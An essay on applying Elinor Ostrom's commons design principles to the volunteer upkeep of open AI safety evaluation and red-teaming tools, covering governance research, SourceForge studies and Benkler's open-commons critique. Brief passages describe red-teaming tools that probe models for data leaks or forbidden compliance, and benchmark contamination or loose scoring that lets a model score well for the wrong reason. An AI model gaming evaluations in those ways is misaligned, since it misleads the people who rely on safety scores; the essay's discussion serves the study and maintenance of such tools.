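# Ostrom's Design Principles and the Volunteer Upkeep of Shared AI Safety Tools

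## Ostrom's principles, peer production and the tools in question

Elinor Ostrom's design principles are eight features common to communities that have kept a shared fishery, pasture, forest or irrigation system going for generations. Ostrom, an American political scientist, drew them from case studies in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines for her book *Governing the Commons* (1990). She received the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2009 for her work on how people govern such resources. Others have since applied the principles beyond natural resources, including to open software.

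AI safety tools are a recent addition to that software. They are open software or data that people use to test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, or to probe them for failures. Anyone may download them for free, but someone has to repair them when a company changes the interface to its model, and someone has to read the code that strangers send in. Volunteers do part of this work, more for some tools than for others.

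The farmers Ostrom studied faced a similar problem, since everyone along a canal wants water but few want to dig out the silt. People disagree about whether her principles can also guide the upkeep of safety tools. Some argue that the principles apply with modest changes. Critics answer that copying software does not use it up, so open software needs different rules from a fishery. Others would pay for the work instead of relying on goodwill.

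### Four kinds of goods

Economists sort goods by two properties. Excludability is how easily someone can keep other people from using a good. Subtractability is how much one person's use leaves less for others. Both come in degrees, but dividing each into high and low gives four kinds of goods.

| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
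| **Hard to keep people out** | Common-pool resource: a fishery, a groundwater basin | Public good: a weather forecast, public security |
| **Easy to keep people out** | Private good: food, a car | Toll good, also called a club good: a theatre, a private club |

A common-pool resource can be man-made. Ostrom's examples include bridges, parking garages and mainframe computers, where users consume processing time. She separates the resource system from the units people take from it. Two farmers can share an irrigation canal, but they cannot both use the same cubic metre of water. Appropriation means taking units out, and provision means doing or paying for the work that keeps the system going.

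The separation matters for software. Free-riding afflicts both public goods and common-pool resources, because people are tempted to leave provision to others whenever nobody can shut them out of the benefits. Crowding and overuse come from subtractability, and Ostrom notes that pure public goods do not suffer from them. For this reason, she warned against applying a theory of public goods to the taking of fish or water. Likewise, rules that ration fish may have nothing to ration in openly licensed code, which looks like a public good because a thousand laboratories can run the same test without wearing it out. But subtractability does apply to the hours of maintainers, the people who review contributions and decide what enters a project.

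### Hardin's pasture and common property

The best-known account of shared resources is pessimistic. In 1968 Garrett Hardin asked readers of the journal *Science* to imagine a pasture "open to all". Each herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain but bears only a share of the damage from overgrazing, so they all keep adding animals and together ruin the pasture. Hardin called this the tragedy of the commons.

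Ostrom illustrated the story with numbers for two herders sharing a meadow that can feed a fixed number of animals. If each grazes half that number, each makes 10 units of profit. If both graze as many as they can sell, both make nothing. If only one holds back, that herder loses 1 and the other makes 11. A herder therefore does better by overgrazing whatever the neighbour does, making 11 instead of 10 if the neighbour holds back, and breaking even instead of losing 1 if the neighbour overgrazes. So both overgraze, although both would be better off if neither did. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

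Many writers concluded that an outside authority had to step in. If the authority always knows who overgrazed, a fine of 2 units is enough, because overgrazing beside a restrained neighbour then brings in 9 units and restraint still brings in 10. Ostrom also considered an authority that makes mistakes. With her payoffs, the fine then deters overgrazing only if the chance of punishing a cheat exceeds the chance of punishing an honest herder by more than 50 percentage points. An inspector who judges 70 per cent of each group correctly punishes 70 per cent of cheats and 30 per cent of honest herders. That gap is only 40 points, so overgrazing still brings in more than restraint. Ostrom believed that such errors were more common than the policy literature assumed.

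Her other objection was that Hardin's pasture is an example of open access, not common property. His herders do not talk to one another, have no rules and cannot turn a newcomer away. Common property is held by a defined group that may keep outsiders out, and its history is very different from that of open access. Officials who confused the two did harm. Nepal's government nationalised forests to protect them, which broke up villages' control over their local woods. Villagers who felt that they had lost their forests began to strip them, and in 1978 the government started to hand land back.

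### How Ostrom arrived at the principles

Ostrom wanted to know why some groups of users escape Hardin's trap and others do not. Anthropologists, historians, engineers and others had already described many cases, mostly without reading each other's work. Her colleagues at Indiana University compiled a bibliography that had nearly 5,000 entries by the time she wrote. The group selected a much smaller set of studies that were based on long fieldwork and reported both the rules people used and the results.

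Ostrom (2008), in *Design Principles of Robust Property-Rights Institutions*, recalls spending weeks rereading cases and redoing statistics in search of the particular rules that made systems succeed. She found none, because the successful systems used different rules. Around Valencia, a farmer took as much water as he needed when his turn came, but could not know exactly when that would be. In Murcia, he had a fixed period at a fixed time, but could not know how much water would flow. In Alicante, farmers could buy extra hours of water at a Sunday auction. So she looked for more general regularities instead, and then checked whether the failed systems shared them, since a regularity found in both could not explain success.

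The book ends this comparison with a table of fourteen entries, of which six are robust, three fragile and five failed. Every robust system had all the principles that applied to it, and no failed system clearly had more than three. Some of this pattern is built in, because Ostrom derived the principles from most of the robust cases and judged each case knowing how it had turned out. The failures are better evidence, and so are three groundwater basins under Los Angeles, which appear in the table twice. Ostrom found two of the principles in place when water producers were racing to pump the basins dry, and all eight after the producers had negotiated limits and set up new institutions. The basins recovered.

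### The eight principles

1. *Clearly defined boundaries.* People know where the resource ends and who may draw on it. Villagers in Törbel, in the Swiss Alps, formed an association in 1483 to regulate their common land. A foreigner who bought land in the village gained no right to the shared pasture.

2. *Rules that fit local conditions and match taking with contributing.* From 1517 no citizen of Törbel could send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. Owners usually owed labour or fees in proportion to the cattle they sent.

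3. *Collective choice.* Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them. In 1435, 84 irrigators from two canals in Valencia met in a monastery to settle who had rights to water, how to share it in bad years, which officials to elect and what fines to charge.

4. *Monitoring.* Those who watch over the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them. At Alanya in Turkey about a hundred fishers drew lots each September for named fishing spots and then moved along by one spot each day. Whoever had a good spot was sure to be there early, so anyone who tried to steal it ran straight into its rightful holder.

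5. *Graduated sanctions.* Penalties start light and grow with the seriousness and repetition of the offence. In the Japanese villages that Ostrom describes, a patrolman who caught an occasional offender on the closed commons might ask for some cash and sake. The heaviest penalties were ostracism and banishment.

6. *Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes.* Valencia's water court has met for centuries on Thursday mornings outside a door of the cathedral. It works without lawyers. The presiding officer questions the parties, and the members decide on the spot.

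7. *Outside authorities leave users free to organise.* Ostrom's clearest example is a violation. The fishers of Port Lameron, in Nova Scotia, had divided their waters by type of gear. Canadian federal officials treated the entire coast as open access and froze the number of herring-net licences without notice, and angry fishers threatened to resist. She rated the local system fragile.

8. *Nested enterprises.* In larger systems, small groups handle local matters inside bigger bodies. Nine irrigation societies on the Bacarra-Vintar River in the Philippines jointly rebuilt a dam of bamboo, banana leaves, sand and rock, which floods could destroy three or four times in a year. Each society ran its own finances and looked after its own smaller canals through teams of five to ten members.

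The principles depend on one another, as Ostrom's account of why people obeyed the rules shows. She borrows the term "quasi-voluntary compliance", which the political scientist Margaret Levi used of taxpayers. People choose to comply, but they know that others who cheat risk punishment. A farmer will keep to his turn as long as he believes that most of his neighbours keep to theirs. This gives him a reason to watch them even if he has no public spirit, because he learns whether he is following the rules while they cheat. An offender who receives a small fine is reminded of the rule and learns that the guards would probably catch his neighbours too.

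The books of fines from Castellón, a Spanish irrigation district much like Valencia's, show that guards and farmers brought 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Around 200 a year were for taking water illegally. Assuming roughly a thousand irrigators with some 25 chances each to steal in a year, Ostrom puts recorded theft at 0.8 per cent of the opportunities. Even if the guards missed three thefts in every four, the rate would be only about 3 per cent. Most fines came to a few pennies. A ruinous penalty for a farmer who took water once, in a desperate week, would have caused resentment and might have lost the system a man who normally followed the rules.

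The users in the long-lived cases had a good deal in common. Their populations had been stable for a long time, and farmers expected their children to work the same land, so a reputation for honesty was valuable. Wealth, skills and ethnicity did not divide the users sharply. They depended heavily on the resource for their income, and the largest group in the book had about 15,000 members. A project whose contributors know each other by username and leave after one contribution lacks most of these advantages, whatever rules it adopts.

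In 1990 Ostrom called her list of principles "quite speculative" and would not say that any of them was a necessary condition for success. She later discussed how to use them in practice without treating them as "blueprints". She did not think that the irrigators and fishers had the principles consciously in mind, any more than an untrained painter can recite the principles of painting. The Ostrom Workshop, the research centre that carries her name, similarly presents them in *Ostrom Design Principles* as underlying "best practices" of robust institutions. The principles leave most practical choices open. A project that accepts the fifth principle, for example, still has to decide what counts as an offence, how heavy the lightest penalty should be and who imposes it.

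### Peer production and one added evaluation

Ostrom's users lived side by side and could exclude strangers, but much open software comes from people who have never met, in projects that welcome anyone competent. In *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm* (2002), the legal scholar Yochai Benkler called this way of working commons-based peer production and treated free software as only its most visible example. By his definition, individuals collaborate on large projects for a mixture of motives, choosing their own tasks and sharing the result, without direction from market prices or a manager.

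According to Benkler, whether a project suits peer production depends on its modularity, its granularity and the cost of integration, not on its total cost or complexity. EdTech Books' *Coase's Penguin, or Linux and the Nature of the Firm*, a short teaching summary, defines modularity as the extent to which a project breaks down into parts that people can do independently, and granularity as the size of those parts. Smaller parts attract more people. Integration, which means checking the parts and fitting them together, must be low-cost.

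Adding an evaluation to a shared repository is a common task in the upkeep of safety tools, and it makes a fair test case. An evaluation is a set of tasks with a scoring method, which people run on a model to measure an ability or a behaviour. The contributor writes code that loads the questions, puts them to a model and marks the answers, then opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project's code. A maintainer accepts or rejects it.

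The task is very modular. Each evaluation can sit in its own folder and connect to the rest of the repository through a common interface. Two people can add evaluations in the same week without coordinating, and a fault in a test of chemistry knowledge need not affect a test of deception. The separation is imperfect because evaluations share software libraries, and a change in the underlying framework can break many of them at once. No single contributor will feel responsible for the repairs.

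The size of the job varies much more. A multiple-choice test with a few hundred questions may take a practised programmer an evening. A test in which a model has to break into a simulated computer network needs a safe environment to run in, software that records every step and a way to tell partial success from failure. Building these can take weeks, and trial runs on a commercial model cost money. A repository that depends on volunteers' spare evenings will tend to collect the simpler tests, which may not be the ones safety researchers most need.

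Integration is the weak point. Ordinary software often crashes when it has a fault, but a faulty evaluation can run smoothly and return a wrong score. For example, if the scoring code accepts any reply that contains the correct letter, a model that mentions all four options before picking the wrong one will get the mark, and nothing in the output will look odd. To catch this, a reviewer has to read individual answers, run the test on a known model and compare the score with the one the test's designers published. This takes judgement as well as time, and a missed error could lead someone to think a dangerous model is safe.

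Writing evaluations, except for large ones, fits Benkler's conditions for peer production fairly well, but checking them does not. In Ostrom's terms, most of the provision problem falls on the few people who check them.

### The tools and who looks after them

Safety tools come in four kinds, and they differ a good deal in how far they depend on unpaid work.

An evaluation framework is general-purpose software that connects to models, runs tasks, applies scoring methods and keeps logs. Inspect is a leading example. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built it and released it as open-source software in 2024. Outsiders contribute fixes and extensions, but salaried engineers do the core work. Inspect would survive if every volunteer left, but it would improve more slowly and lose some add-ons.

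Evaluation implementations are the individual tests written to run on such a framework. Inspect Evals collects many of them for Inspect. The institute set it up with Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. Outside contributors, many of them unpaid, have written a large share of the tests, while paid staff have done much of the reviewing. The project would suffer if it lost either its volunteers or the public money that pays the reviewers.

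EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness is both a framework and a large collection of ready-made tests. Most of the tests measure general ability rather than danger, but safety researchers also use the harness. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who met on Discord, and it became a nonprofit research institute with paid staff in 2023. It has employed some of the harness's maintainers. The harness has the strongest volunteer tradition of the tools discussed here, but it too has needed paid people to maintain it.

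Red-teaming tools attack a model to find out how it fails. The program garak sends large numbers of prepared prompts to a model and checks the replies for failures such as leaked data or compliance with a forbidden request. Leon Derczynski, a computer scientist, started it in 2023, and the chipmaker NVIDIA later adopted the project. NVIDIA staff now lead it, with help from outside contributors. Microsoft's red team created PyRIT, which has relied on Microsoft employees from the start. Anthropic's researchers wrote Petri, released in 2025, in which one AI model holds long simulated conversations with another and a third model grades the transcripts. All three tools are open to outside contributions, but paid staff built PyRIT and Petri, and a company has backed garak for most of its existence.

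The last kind is test data, meaning the questions, prompts and answers. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI led the work in 2024, together with academics and paid technical consultants. A data set like this needs little daily repair, but it can lose its value because the questions and answers are public, and a model that has seen them in training will score well for the wrong reason. Researchers call this contamination. Volunteers can't reverse it, and replacing the questions requires experts whose time is expensive.

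Inspect Evals and EleutherAI's harness therefore come closest to Ostrom's cases, in which the users of a resource also maintained it. The company red-teaming tools are a looser match because an employer pays for their maintenance and can stop paying without asking the users.

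## The view that the eight principles carry over to shared software

A volunteer who checks a stranger's evaluation is in much the same position as a farmer who helps clear a shared canal. Each is willing to help as long as others do, but can't be sure that they will. People who believe that Ostrom's principles carry over to software start from this similarity. They think the principles solve a problem of trust that arises whenever a group has to maintain something together, whether or not use wears it out.

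Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) explain in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* that Ostrom assumed people make mistakes, pick up norms and adjust their behaviour to what others do. In their account, rules that reduce people's uncertainty about one another allow trust and reciprocity to grow, which makes collective action possible.

In a repository of evaluations, each principle would remove a particular reason for distrust. Reviewers who know who else has agreed to review can tell whether they are doing more than their share. If the people who submit the most tests also do the most checking, nobody feels used. Contributors are more likely to accept a rule they helped to write, and more likely to follow it if they can see others doing so. A light response to a first careless submission keeps an honest beginner in the project and shows everyone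 that the standard matters. A quick way to settle quarrels stops them from driving people out. Few volunteers will bother to write rules that a sponsor can cancel overnight. Small teams let people get to know one another even in a large project.

This reasoning does not depend on the shared resource being water or pasture. The evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson, writing with Ostrom and Cox in 2013, argued that the principles apply to many kinds of groups whose members must cooperate towards a common goal. Charlotte Hess and Ostrom had already extended the idea of a commons to knowledge in 2007. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) summarises their reason, which is that both the labour of curating knowledge and the infrastructure that stores it can run short. The Philippine farmers who kept rebuilding the Bacarra-Vintar dam likewise had to share out work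 as well as water.

If the argument is right, groups that follow the principles should do better than groups that do not, whether they maintain software or manage shared land. The evidence for this is much stronger for land than for software.

### The record in forests, fisheries and irrigation

Cox and colleagues, all then at Indiana University, collected 91 studies published after Ostrom's book. They searched academic databases, journals and the library of Ostrom's own research centre, and followed up references. Two people scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive), and kept the lower score when they disagreed. If their impression differed from the study author's conclusion, they followed the author's conclusion.

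The mean score was 3.73, slightly below 4, which meant "moderately supportive". The 46 detailed case studies averaged 3.85, the 28 syntheses 4.04 and the eight statistical studies 3.50. The nine papers that argued mainly from theory were the least supportive, averaging 2.33. Support did not differ significantly between forests, fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. The 31 studies that never mentioned Ostrom's principles averaged 3.97 and the 60 that set out to assess them averaged 3.60, a difference that could be due to chance, so there is no sign that her admirers produced the result.

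The detailed studies yielded 77 cases, each a place where one or more communities managed a resource. The team counted a case as a success if its author reported successful long-term environmental management, and as a failure if the author reported a clear breakdown of collective action and management. They left the outcome blank if it was ambiguous or mixed. They also split three of the principles in two, then recorded whether each principle was present, absent or not mentioned. In the table below, a case supports a principle if the case succeeded with the principle present or failed with it absent.

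| Principle | Successful cases that had it | Failed cases that had it | Supporting cases for each contrary one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Clear who the users are | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 | 5.3 |
| 1b. Clear limits to the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 | 2.2 |
| 2a. Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 5.0 |
| 2b. Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 10.0 |
| 3. Users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 | 2.8 |
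| 4a. Monitors are present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 | 3.8 |
| 4b. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 | 11.7 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 | 2.3 |
| 6. Cheap, quick dispute settlement | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 | 3.2 |
| 7. Freedom to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.2 |
| 8. Nested enterprises | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 2.0 |

The successful and failed cases differed most in whether monitors answered to the users. Having monitors at all distinguished them less, since ten of the failed cases had them too. Two forests in Nepal show why this accountability might matter. In one, households paid two guards out of their own contributions and supervised their work. In the other, local authorities paid the guards, villagers did not oversee them, and people were starting to take too much wood by the end of the study.

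Nested enterprises had the weakest association with success. They were common in successful cases but also present in 13 of 20 failures, and theirs was the only association not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level (p = 0.065). Missing that threshold means little, because freedom to organise met it with a table that differs by a single case. Ostrom also meant nested enterprises, the eighth principle, for resources that are part of larger systems, so a small community could do well without them.

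The gaps in the data are a bigger problem. No principle has usable information from more than 63 of the 77 cases. The figures for graduated sanctions come from 36 cases, and those for matching benefits to contributions from only 22. Authors may not have left things out at random. Someone who admires a thriving irrigation system might describe its guards at length, while someone recording a collapse might write about the timber market instead. The gaps also led Cox and colleagues to analyse each principle separately, so their results cannot show whether the principles work as a set, as Ostrom thought, or whether two or three produce most of the effect and the others tend to occur alongside them.

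Selection bias is another worry, because the cases are communities that had some common-property arrangement and that a researcher chose to write about. Groups that never managed to organise are likely to be missing.

The table also doesn't show what caused what. A study of 48 irrigation systems in south India found more cooperation where there was a guard, but a study of 95 community forests in India found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was already in trouble. Guards could also be linked to success without causing it, if prosperous groups can better afford them. Singleton and Taylor argued in 1992 that Ostrom's successful groups were communities of people who were vulnerable to one another, and that this enabled them to adopt the principles. If Singleton and Taylor are right, copying the principles into a repository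 full of passing contributors will achieve little.

Cox and colleagues concluded that the principles were well supported but incomplete, and that they should be read as probabilistic. They did not test large systems beyond the community level, and they expected that the best arrangements for common-pool resources would probably differ from those for public goods. Their review is good evidence that the principles describe successful villages, but applying them to software requires separate evidence.

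### What SourceForge projects had in common

Charles Schweik wrote his doctorate under Ostrom and later applied her approach to open software. Schweik and English (2012), in *Internet Success*, studied projects on SourceForge, then the largest site for hosting them. Much of the earlier research had looked at famous successes such as Linux, and they wanted to study ordinary projects and failures as well. They analysed records of 107,747 projects from 2006 and a second set from 2009, which Schweik (2013), in *Sustainability in Open Source Software Commons*, puts at 174,333 projects. In 2009 the team also sent a survey to the administrators of 50,000 randomly chosen projects, and 1,403 replied, just under 3 per cent.

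The researchers defined success separately for two stages. In the first stage, a project succeeded if it produced a public release, and counted as abandoned if it went a year without one. After that, it succeeded if it made at least three releases spread over six months or more and had more than ten downloads. It counted as abandoned if it stalled for a year before its third release. In the 2006 data, 35 per cent of projects had been abandoned before a first release and 28 per cent after it. Only 15 per cent had succeeded in the later stage, and the rest were too recent to judge. The researchers checked 300 projects by hand and found errors in about 6 per cent.

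This is a low standard for a study of upkeep. A project that put out three releases in one year and then became inactive still counts as a success, whereas the systems Ostrom called robust lasted for generations.

Schweik and English found that formal governance went with success, which clearly favours Ostrom's side. Among 660 projects past their first release, only 16 had formal governance, and 15 of those were successful. This contradicts the programmer Eric Raymond's argument that every extra requirement drives contributors away, which implies that formal rules should go with abandonment. The direction of cause is again uncertain, since a successful project attracts people and may need rules because of them. Larger projects did tend to have more formal rules. Past the first release, projects averaged 1.5 developers where daily work followed very informal rules, and 4.6 where it followed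 a formal document alone. But only 24 of 630 later-stage projects reported becoming more formal over time.

Other results fit poorly with the view that all eight principles carry over. Few of these projects settled their rules together, as the irrigators who met in a Valencian monastery did. In 72 per cent of the successful later-stage projects, one person, known among programmers as a "benevolent dictator", made all the major decisions. The share was 84 per cent among abandoned projects, so sharing power was weakly associated with success. Before the first release, however, one-person rule was slightly more common among the successful projects, though that difference could be due to chance.

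The findings on trust and reciprocity matter more because the argument for carrying the principles over depends on them. Respondents from most projects with several developers reported some or a lot of trust, whether or not the project succeeded. Before the first release, respondents from 16 per cent of successful projects strongly agreed that members contributed because they knew a particular colleague would too, compared with 8 per cent of abandoned ones. After the first release, the two groups no longer differed in reciprocity.

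Defenders of the principles can fairly reply that a condition nearly every project meets may still be necessary, even though it cannot explain why some fail. More importantly, 58 per cent of the replies about later-stage projects came from projects with a single developer, who has nobody to trust or distrust. When the researchers put all their variables into one model, the best predictors of later success were downloads, bug tracker activity, open source experience, leadership and help from outside the team. Governance was not among them, but with so many one-person projects in the sample, this was a weak test that neither confirms nor refutes the principles for larger teams.

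The study also weakens the idea that trust depends on a close local community. Most teams with several members reported trust even though they rarely or never all met in person. According to Schweik, over 58 per cent of successful projects gained a developer from another continent. The mutual vulnerability that Singleton and Taylor describe may therefore be less essential online, at least for teams of two or three.

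The survey may also have missed some rules. The researchers interviewed developers of mapping software and found that many operating rules were built into the version control system, the program that records every change and controls who can make one. The system enforces these rules automatically, and developers did not always think of them as rules. A project whose developers call it informal may therefore have strict boundaries and constant monitoring.

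Schweik advises project leaders to keep rules lean, and to formalise them if the team grows and needs it. He adds that the evidence for formalising rules is limited, because few projects in the data had ten or more developers. An evaluation repository with dozens of contributors falls in that little-studied range.

Most differences between successful and failed projects were more mundane. Leaders of successful projects put in more hours, set clear goals, and kept good documentation and a decent website. Successful later-stage projects were more likely to have small tasks ready for people with little time, which fits Benkler's point about granularity. They were also more likely to have financial support (44 per cent against 21 per cent).

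### Open data and AI benchmarks

Two later works adapt each principle to digital resources. In *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common*, Linåker and Runeson (2022) re-examined three open-data projects they had studied before and compared them with earlier research on Wikipedia and on Drupal, an open-source system for building websites. One project shares road images and sensor data for self-driving vehicles. Another shares alarm data from the control systems of the European Spallation Source, a large research facility. In the third, the Swedish Public Employment Service publishes job adverts and a classification of skills.

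The main finding is that a natural commons has to limit use, whereas a digital one has to encourage it. With more users, more people notice faults and have a reason to fix them. But more use also takes up more of the maintainers' time, since they have more questions to answer and more contributions to check. Governance therefore has to attract contributions while keeping them within what the maintainers can handle. These aims can conflict. If a call for new evaluations brings in ten tests, for example, the maintainers have to review all ten.

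Linåker and Runeson think that clear boundaries and collective choice carry over largely as they are. Dispute settlement, freedom to organise and nesting need a new idea of what is local, because an online project can have members anywhere. There, a working group takes the place of the village. The remaining three principles change in substance:

- *Fit between rules and conditions.* The rules have to prevent too little use and too few contributions, where a fishery's rules prevent overuse.
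- *Monitoring.* Much of it runs through whoever operates the platform. The Swedish job service issues keys that identify each user's software, so it can count requests.
- *Graduated sanctions.* The operator can withdraw a key, although the job service has used keys mainly to warn people of technical changes. Users can punish the operator in turn by complaining, withholding data or leaving to start a rival version.

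This evidence is weaker than the SourceForge study. The three projects were small, and the study did not compare them with projects that had failed. It used Ostrom's principles to organise the analysis, so it could show that the principles fit the cases but not that following them keeps a project going. In two of the three, a single organisation governed the project and took advice from the others, which falls short of collective choice.

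If these changes let the second principle mean limiting use in one place and promoting it in another, the principle may fit almost any project and so explain little. But its other half, the requirement that benefits match contributions, means the same thing for a canal and a code repository. Cox and colleagues found it in 11 of 12 successes and only one of ten failures. A large company that uses a safety tool every day but never helps maintain it would plainly breach this requirement.

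Garrido-Merchán, a researcher at Comillas Pontifical University in Madrid, extends the principles to AI itself, applying each of the eight to five kinds of resource: data, computing power, models, energy, and a layer of "knowledge and evaluation" that includes benchmarks and open toolchains. On this account, a benchmark is a governed commons if it has clear contribution rules, accountable maintainers and a way to retire contaminated questions. A benchmark that its authors publish once and never revisit is an open-access resource that decays, like Hardin's pasture.

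That means monitoring the condition of the test as well as the conduct of its users. Cox and colleagues had proposed the same division for natural resources. In a comparison of four American oyster fisheries, the two that regularly assessed their stocks appeared more sustainable. The equivalent for an evaluation would be to rerun it on a schedule and check for broken scoring or signs of contamination.

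Garrido-Merchán considers the evaluation layer strong on voluntary contribution and on nesting, since repositories often sit within foundations and wider standards bodies. It is weak on sanctions and free-riding. The richest organisations gain most from a popular benchmark and do least to maintain it, and a community can do little about this except shun them. Licences that require users to give something back might help, but enforcing them is an open problem. Garrido-Merchán also argues that a commons covering only one kind of resource is fragile. This is a concern for safety tools, because volunteers may govern their code well and still depend on a company for access to the model they want to test.

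These are conceptual arguments. The paper's ratings of how far each principle has developed are its author's judgement, and the paper does not follow the maintainers of any benchmark over time. It also credits Schweik and English with showing that clear governance separates lasting projects from abandoned ones, which overstates their finding.

### What the principles would mean for a safety tool

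Proponents of this view look for software arrangements that do the same job as institutions such as Spain's water courts, rather than copying those institutions. The table lists a proposed arrangement for each principle, for a volunteer-run collection of evaluations. Each proposal still has to be tested against how such tools are used, checked and governed in practice.

| Principle | What its holders would build into the tool |
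|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Anyone may use the tool. A public list names the people who can approve changes, and a written scope states which tests the project accepts. |
| 2. Rules that fit conditions and match taking with contributing | Tests that are harder to check need more evidence from the contributor. People who submit tests review other people's in return, and organisations that rely on the tool lend staff time. |
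| 3. Collective choice | Regular contributors and reviewers can propose changes to the rules and vote on them. |
| 4. Monitoring | Reviewers come from the contributors or answer to them. The project reruns its tests on a schedule to find broken scoring and contamination. |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | A first careless pull request comes back with a pointer to the rule. Repeated ones lead to a cap on open submissions, then a suspension, and finally a ban. |
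| 6. Cheap and quick dispute settlement | A contributor can appeal against a rejection to a maintainer who was not involved, and gets a short public answer by a set date. |
| 7. Freedom to organise | The sponsor agrees in writing not to override the project's rules without consulting its members. An open licence lets them leave with a copy of the code. |
| 8. Nested enterprises | Small teams look after tests in their own fields, such as biology or computer security. A central group maintains the shared software and minimum standards. |

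## The view that open software needs different rules from fisheries

The rule in the first row of this table lets anyone use the tool, which would have alarmed people in most of the villages in Ostrom's book. Those who think her principles apply to open software treat this as an adjustment to the rule about boundaries. Their critics think it changes the whole problem. They argue that if nobody needs to ration the code, rules designed for rationing serve no purpose and may drive away people who would be welcome.

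The best-known critics are legal scholars. They start from a different example of a shared resource, the public road, though they do not dispute what Ostrom found in Valencia or Törbel.

### Irrigation districts and public roads

In his 2011 conference paper *Between Spanish Huertas and the Open Road*, Benkler separates two lines of research that share the word "commons". The huertas are the irrigated farmlands that Ostrom described in Spain. One line studies scarce resources held by a defined group, which keeps outsiders away and makes its own rules for sharing. The other studies resources that anyone may use on the same terms, such as highways, city squares, the basic protocols of the Internet and books whose copyright has expired. Several thousand farmers can run an irrigation system together, but a transport network may carry hundreds of millions of people a day.

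Benkler distinguishes private property from an open commons by asking when the sheriff will come to remove someone. A landowner can have a walker removed, and can sell that right to someone else. On a public road, no traveller can have another removed just for being there, or buy the power to do so. The road still has rules, such as speed limits, but they apply to everyone alike. Common property is a mixture of the two. The cow owners of Törbel shared their pasture among themselves, but it was as closed to foreigners as any private field.

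The freedom to use something without asking is most valuable when people cannot predict what they will need. In Benkler's example, a picnic host with a small garden is sure of having room for 15 guests, while a host who chooses the park risks finding it crowded but can invite 50 people and let them bring friends. Telephone companies faced a similar choice when smartphones overloaded their networks. AT&T set up WiFi hotspots, on frequencies that anyone may use, instead of leasing extra radio spectrum. Benkler reports that WiFi came to carry between 35 and 65 per cent of mobile data.

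AI testing involves the same uncertainty. Someone who writes a test for deception cannot know whether its next user will be a regulator, a student or an engineer checking a model just before its release. If they all had to apply for membership first, some of the most useful runs would never happen. Benkler argues that rules for scarce water work badly for a resource like this, and he warns against trying to "shoehorn" problems about freedom of use into solutions meant for managing scarcity.

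Benkler took the example of roads from the legal scholar Carol Rose. Her *The Comedy of the Commons* (1986) examined legal doctrines that opened private roads, waterways and squares to the general public. These doctrines puzzled economists who expected land to become more private as it became more valuable. Her explanation, as Benkler reports it, was that such places gain value as more people use them. Each new trader who can reach a market gives the others one more person to deal with, and this gain can outweigh the crowding, unlike in Hardin's pasture, where each herder makes things worse for everyone else.

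A safety test can gain value in the same way. One laboratory's score means little by itself, but if forty laboratories run the same test, each can see how its model compares. However, a popular test is more likely to leak into training data, which limits the gain in a way that does not apply to roads.

*The Internet is a Semicommons* (Grimmelmann 2010) points out that these two bodies of theory give opposite advice about size. Theorists of physical resources recommend keeping the group small, while theorists of shared information recommend letting in as many people as possible. Grimmelmann proposes to resolve the conflict with the idea of a semicommons, a term that the property theorist Henry Smith used for fields where farmers grew crops on private strips but grazed their sheep across all of them. Grimmelmann sees the Internet as a similar mixture of privately owned computers and shared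 communication. Benkler rejects the label, arguing that a highway is still public even though the cars on it are private.

A code repository is better described as a mixture of open access and common property. Benkler himself notes that anyone's freedom to copy a program and change their own version is open access, while getting code into the official release resembles common property. Much of the disagreement over Ostrom's principles depends on whether a writer is thinking of the copies or the official release.

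### Where software departs from fish and water

Copying code takes nothing from anyone else. Schweik and English (2007) observe in *Tragedy of the FOSS Commons?* that "over-harvested" free/libre and open source software (FOSS) would simply be popular software. Economists add that an extra copy costs almost nothing, so a fee or an entry test that turns a user away loses a benefit and saves nothing. This weakens Ostrom's first principle where it limits who may use the resource, and the part of the second that limits how much each person takes. It also removes the reason to monitor use and punish overuse. The exceptions are the things around the code that can run short, such as reviewers' hours and secret test questions.

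Free-riding also does less damage to open software. A farmer who takes water but never cleans the canal leaves his neighbours with less water and more digging. Someone who downloads an evaluation and gives nothing back leaves the project no worse off, and may later report that one of the questions has a wrong answer. The project would gain nothing by expelling them. This weakens the case for requiring that benefits match contributions, and for any sanctions to enforce that requirement.

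Users can still be a burden, as an imaginary case in Schweik and English's paper illustrates. Dana starts a project, and John sends her questions about it. Answering takes time that she could spend on other work, but she hopes that he will eventually contribute. If he keeps asking things that the manual explains, she may stop replying. His download took none of her time, so maintainers in her position have reason to limit requests for help but not downloads.

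Ostrom's defenders have a better reply, which is that unfairness can discourage volunteers. A volunteer who spends her weekends repairing a test may give up when she learns that a rich company relies on it and has never helped, even though the company took nothing from her. Cox and colleagues found that matching benefits to contributions was associated with success, but in the places they studied, people who shirked usually also took something. The finding therefore doesn't show how much unfairness volunteers will tolerate when it does them no direct harm.

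Contributors who lose an argument over an open tool can fork it, copying all of the code and developing it separately, an option that Valencian irrigators who disliked the rules of 1435 did not have with their canal. Forking requires no vote or court, and maintainers who know this have a reason to listen to dissenters even if no rule obliges them to. It therefore weakens the case for collective choice and for formal dispute settlement. It also makes a ban, the heaviest sanction, less severe, since people banned from a project can keep using and changing its code.

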